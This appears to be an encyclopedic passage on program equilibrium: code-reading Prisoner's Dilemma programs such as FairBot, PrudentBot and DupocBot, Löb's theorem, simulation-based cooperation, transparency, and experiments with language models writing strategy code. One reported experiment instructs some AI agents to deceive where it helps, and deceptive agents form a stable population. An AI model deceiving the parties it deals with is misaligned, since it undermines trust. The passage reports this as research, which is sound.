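Nakayama also proved that for every kin-recognizing program there is another program that the whole family can exploit. Howard's listing gives a simple example of this. Suppose someone changes the listing so that it plays moves, then adds a line 365 containing only REM and leaves the stored lines as they were. The new program still compares its opponents with the old listing, so it cooperates with the original program. The original finds line 365 where line 370 should be, so it defects and gets 3, while the new program gets 0. The new program also defects against its own copies.

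The general proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide which programs behave like a kin-recognizer *x*. An algorithm can decide which programs are *x*'s kin, so the two sets must differ. Since all of *x*'s kin behave like *x*, some program *z* must behave like *x* without being its kin. This program cooperates with every member of *x*'s family, and they all defect against it.

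Nakayama calls this altruism and attributes it to the limits of computation, since no such program could exist if programs could recognize everything that behaves as they do. The behavior is better described as a failure to be recognized. It also doesn't last in a population, because the family can invade. When *z* meets its own copy, both defect and get 1, while a member of the family that meets *z* gets 3.

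Two families of kin-recognizers with different ancestors still defect against each other. Nakayama considered a program that would cooperate with kin-recognizers of every family, but Rice's theorem rules this out as well. Recognizing kin-recognizers of every family is even harder than deciding whether a program stops. One can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no procedure can reliably confirm either that a program is a kin-recognizer or that it isn't. These results apply to tests that must work for every program, so a program may still be able to establish how a particular opponent will behave.

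## Programs that prove or simulate what the opponent will do

A program can avoid the problem posed by Rice's theorem if it cooperates only when it finds evidence about its current opponent and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues designed programs of this kind at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit AI safety group, held in Berkeley in April 2013. They quoted Howard's statement of the argument from similarity at length, but thought that MIRROR, which they called a "CliqueBot", cooperated with far too few programs. Their own programs search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. Contests between such programs are called "modal combat", after the modal logic that determines their outcomes.

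### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs through their Gödel numbers. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too.

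It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation fits their rule, but so, it seems, does mutual defection, with each failing to find a proof about the other. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, let S ⊢ P mean that S proves P, and let □P be the statement that a proof of P exists in S. Löb's theorem is then:

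If S ⊢ (□P → P), then S ⊢ P.

If the system can prove that P is true if P has a proof, then it can prove P. For two FairBots, let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. FairBot cooperates whenever it has a proof that its opponent will. The opponent here is FairBot, so a proof of P would make P true. Peano arithmetic can establish this from FairBot's code, which gives □P → P.
2. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
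3. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence Ψ that states, "If Ψ has a proof, then P." Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and from these two facts it can prove P. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if Ψ has a proof, then P. This is what Ψ states, so the argument has proved Ψ, and P follows.

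Two FairBots can cooperate even if their texts differ. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The first program's rule gives □B → A, and the second's gives □A → B. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so the two rules make both true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that "A and B" is provable. This argument uses only the programs' rules, so FairBots cooperate even if one has extra spaces or they are written in different programming languages. Some FairBots that use different axioms also cooperate. This solves Howard's extra-space problem for programs whose cooperation can be proved.

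### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always plays C, and so gets 2 where it could safely get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore introduced PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, the program that always plays D. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets both conditions, and so does another PrudentBot.

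The second proof needs stronger axioms. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot would find one if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but only for this proof.

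With Howard's payoffs, the programs score as follows against each opponent:

| | MIRROR | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRROR** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues defended exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, though doing so may seem unkind. They gave the example of a person with a cold who would rather stay home than infect friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital but almost certainly won't, so it technically "cooperates", yet nobody thinks the person should spread it in return. The example works because a virus has no interests that matter to the person, and it is less persuasive when CooperateBot acts for a human being.

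PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent either. A program that cooperates only with those that can be shown to cooperate with DefectBot would defect against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above is not quite a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version that always stops, called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters and cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate. If *k* is 10, it defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof is that short.

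A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that two copies of this program cooperate if *k* is large enough. But when the three presented the program to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the copies would defect. They usually reasoned that a proof about one copy must include a proof about the other, which must include another proof about the first, so it could never fit into *k* characters. A self-referring sentence makes this endless nesting unnecessary.

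The same theorem leads to the opposite result for CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies with a large *k* each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. This happens even though CupodBot seems more cooperative, since it never exploits its opponent.

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Exchanging C and D everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

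Because of surprises like these, Critch and colleagues named the study of games between agents that can read each other's code "open-source game theory". They wanted the field to cover more than program equilibrium, because programmers can hardly choose the best program if they cannot predict what a given pair of programs will do.

The main practical objection is that checking every string of up to *k* characters takes time that grows exponentially with *k*. Critch and colleagues answered that the order of the search does not matter, so a program could start with the known proof that two DupocBots cooperate and finish almost at once. This works for opponents the programmer foresaw, but a program facing unfamiliar code would still need a good general method of finding proofs.

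### Simulation with a random exit

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld returned to simulation, which Howard had found to end in a regress. Oesterheld's program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the resulting move. When two such programs meet, each usually simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating, and every program up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.01, a chain contains 100 runs on average.

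Two copies of Howard's *N*-step forecaster also simulate each other, but they run out of steps and play D. Changing this fallback to C would be unsafe because an opponent could run for more than *N* steps and then defect. Oesterheld's program would wait for that opponent to finish and copy its D, except when it took the random exit. But an opponent that never stops can keep it waiting forever.

The program is not strictly unexploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With Howard's payoffs, DefectBot's expected payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε. If ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

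In a 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that the simulating program and the proof-based programs also cooperate with each other. The simulating program copies DupocBot's cooperation, so if DupocBot found a proof that the simulating program cooperates, both would cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies again. The simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot needs a small change to make it accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability. MIRROR cooperates with none of these programs.

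Simulation has an advantage over proof when the opponent is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the network. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, pointed out that the method stops working with three players. Each program then has two opponents to simulate, so each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. With ε at 0.01 this is 1.98, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always help, because a program that sees this opponent defect may not know whether the opponent was punishing the third player.

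Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation they run. The programs can then achieve every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the threat point. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation without shared random numbers cannot produce all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

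### Language models as authors and readers

Theorists designed all these programs by hand, and programs written by other people have had trouble using their opponents' code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) reports that the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Language models can now read and write such programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) connects this ability to Cooperative AI, which studies how AI agents acting for different people can reach outcomes that benefit all of them. An agent negotiating for a client should cooperate only when that is in the client's interest, and letting agents read each other's code is one way to make cooperation serve that interest.

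The first experiment tested whether models understand strategic code. Each model read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84% when random strings replaced all names. The models therefore relied mainly on the logic of the code.

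In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and could rewrite them at each stage after seeing the opponent's previous program. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times. They told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

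The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble TIT FOR TAT. The agents still responded to each other, but did so by rewriting their programs between stages. This is weak evidence about Howard's one-shot problem, because a program that can see earlier moves has less need to read code.

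Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs in a standard evolutionary model, replicator dynamics, in which types that earn more than average become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

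Glass used nine strategies, each a short document in plain English rather than code. Players took turns dividing a sum of 60. On each turn, a language model applied the divider's strategy to the other player's document to decide whether the divider would share the sum equally or take all of it. Glass's payoffs grow more slowly as the sums get larger, which makes a pair of turns a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, that player gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43.

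Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions for the nine strategies, including each strategy's decision against a copy of itself. Two other models agreed with 96% and 97.5% of its answers. The three highest-scoring strategies all shared with some opponents but not others. A strategy called "Mirror" won with 59.06 points, while always sharing scored 48.08 and always taking came last with 40.43.

Despite its name, Glass's Mirror resembles FairBot more than Howard's MIRROR. It shares if and only if the other player would share with it, however the other document is worded. When two such strategies meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rules. Löb's theorem settles this for FairBot, whereas here sharing was simply the language model's output. The ranking also depends on which strategies Glass included, and seven of the nine were conditional.

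### How much the players need to see

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed a population of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. None was an exact-match program like MIRROR. They used the proof checker Lean to verify what each pair would do. The results for two pairs depend on an open question about the length of certain proofs, so they ran the analysis once for each possible answer.

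When the programs could read each other fully, the game had 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can construct all the others. These fell into three groups:

| | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 1 | 2 |
| **A single mixed equilibrium** | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| **Full defection** | 0 | 0 |

Mutual defection gives each player 0 in this game, rather than 1 as in Howard's. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with a probability of at least one ninth. All the simulated populations evolved to full cooperation under the researchers' main assumption about the open question, and 95.9% did so under the other assumption. DupocBot was sometimes the only program left, but more often CooperateBot and a tit-for-tat program survived alongside it.

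They then limited the programs' information about their opponents. Each program received a list of possible opponents and their probabilities, and cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a high enough total probability. The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify the opponent exactly.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. In one series, where programs required a probability of at least 0.8 before they cooperated, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. A transparency of 0.14 was enough when programs required a probability of only 0.5, but full transparency was necessary when they required certainty. However, some populations cycled at low transparency,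 and there was no single threshold under the other assumption about proof lengths.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change their program's move without changing what the opponent sees, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An opponent can therefore learn a great deal about a program, such as who wrote it, and cooperation can still be impossible.

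Real AI systems are seldom fully transparent to each other, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists two other obstacles to relying on full transparency. It allows many equilibria, some of them worse for the players than those of the original game. It is also hard to combine with machine learning, because at least one neural network would have to take as input another network at least as large as itself.

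The paper's alternative is to show each agent a single number that measures how different the two agents are. In its simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and the player's agent cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 4 and the other gets 0.

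If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and get 3. If one of them lowers the threshold to ½, the gap becomes ½, so that player's agent always defects, while the other agent still cooperates half the time. The player who switched then gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, which is less than 3. With a suitable measure of difference, this approach can support every outcome that both players prefer to the threat point.

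MIRROR is an extreme case, in which any difference leads to defection. A graded measure of similarity can make the extra-space problem less severe, because a small difference need only make cooperation slightly less likely. But someone has to supply a similarity score that both sides trust.

The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −5. Networks that started from random settings and learned only by adapting to each other did not cooperate in any of 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and randomly generated opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this training, but cooperated less once they began adapting to each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation,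 and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.
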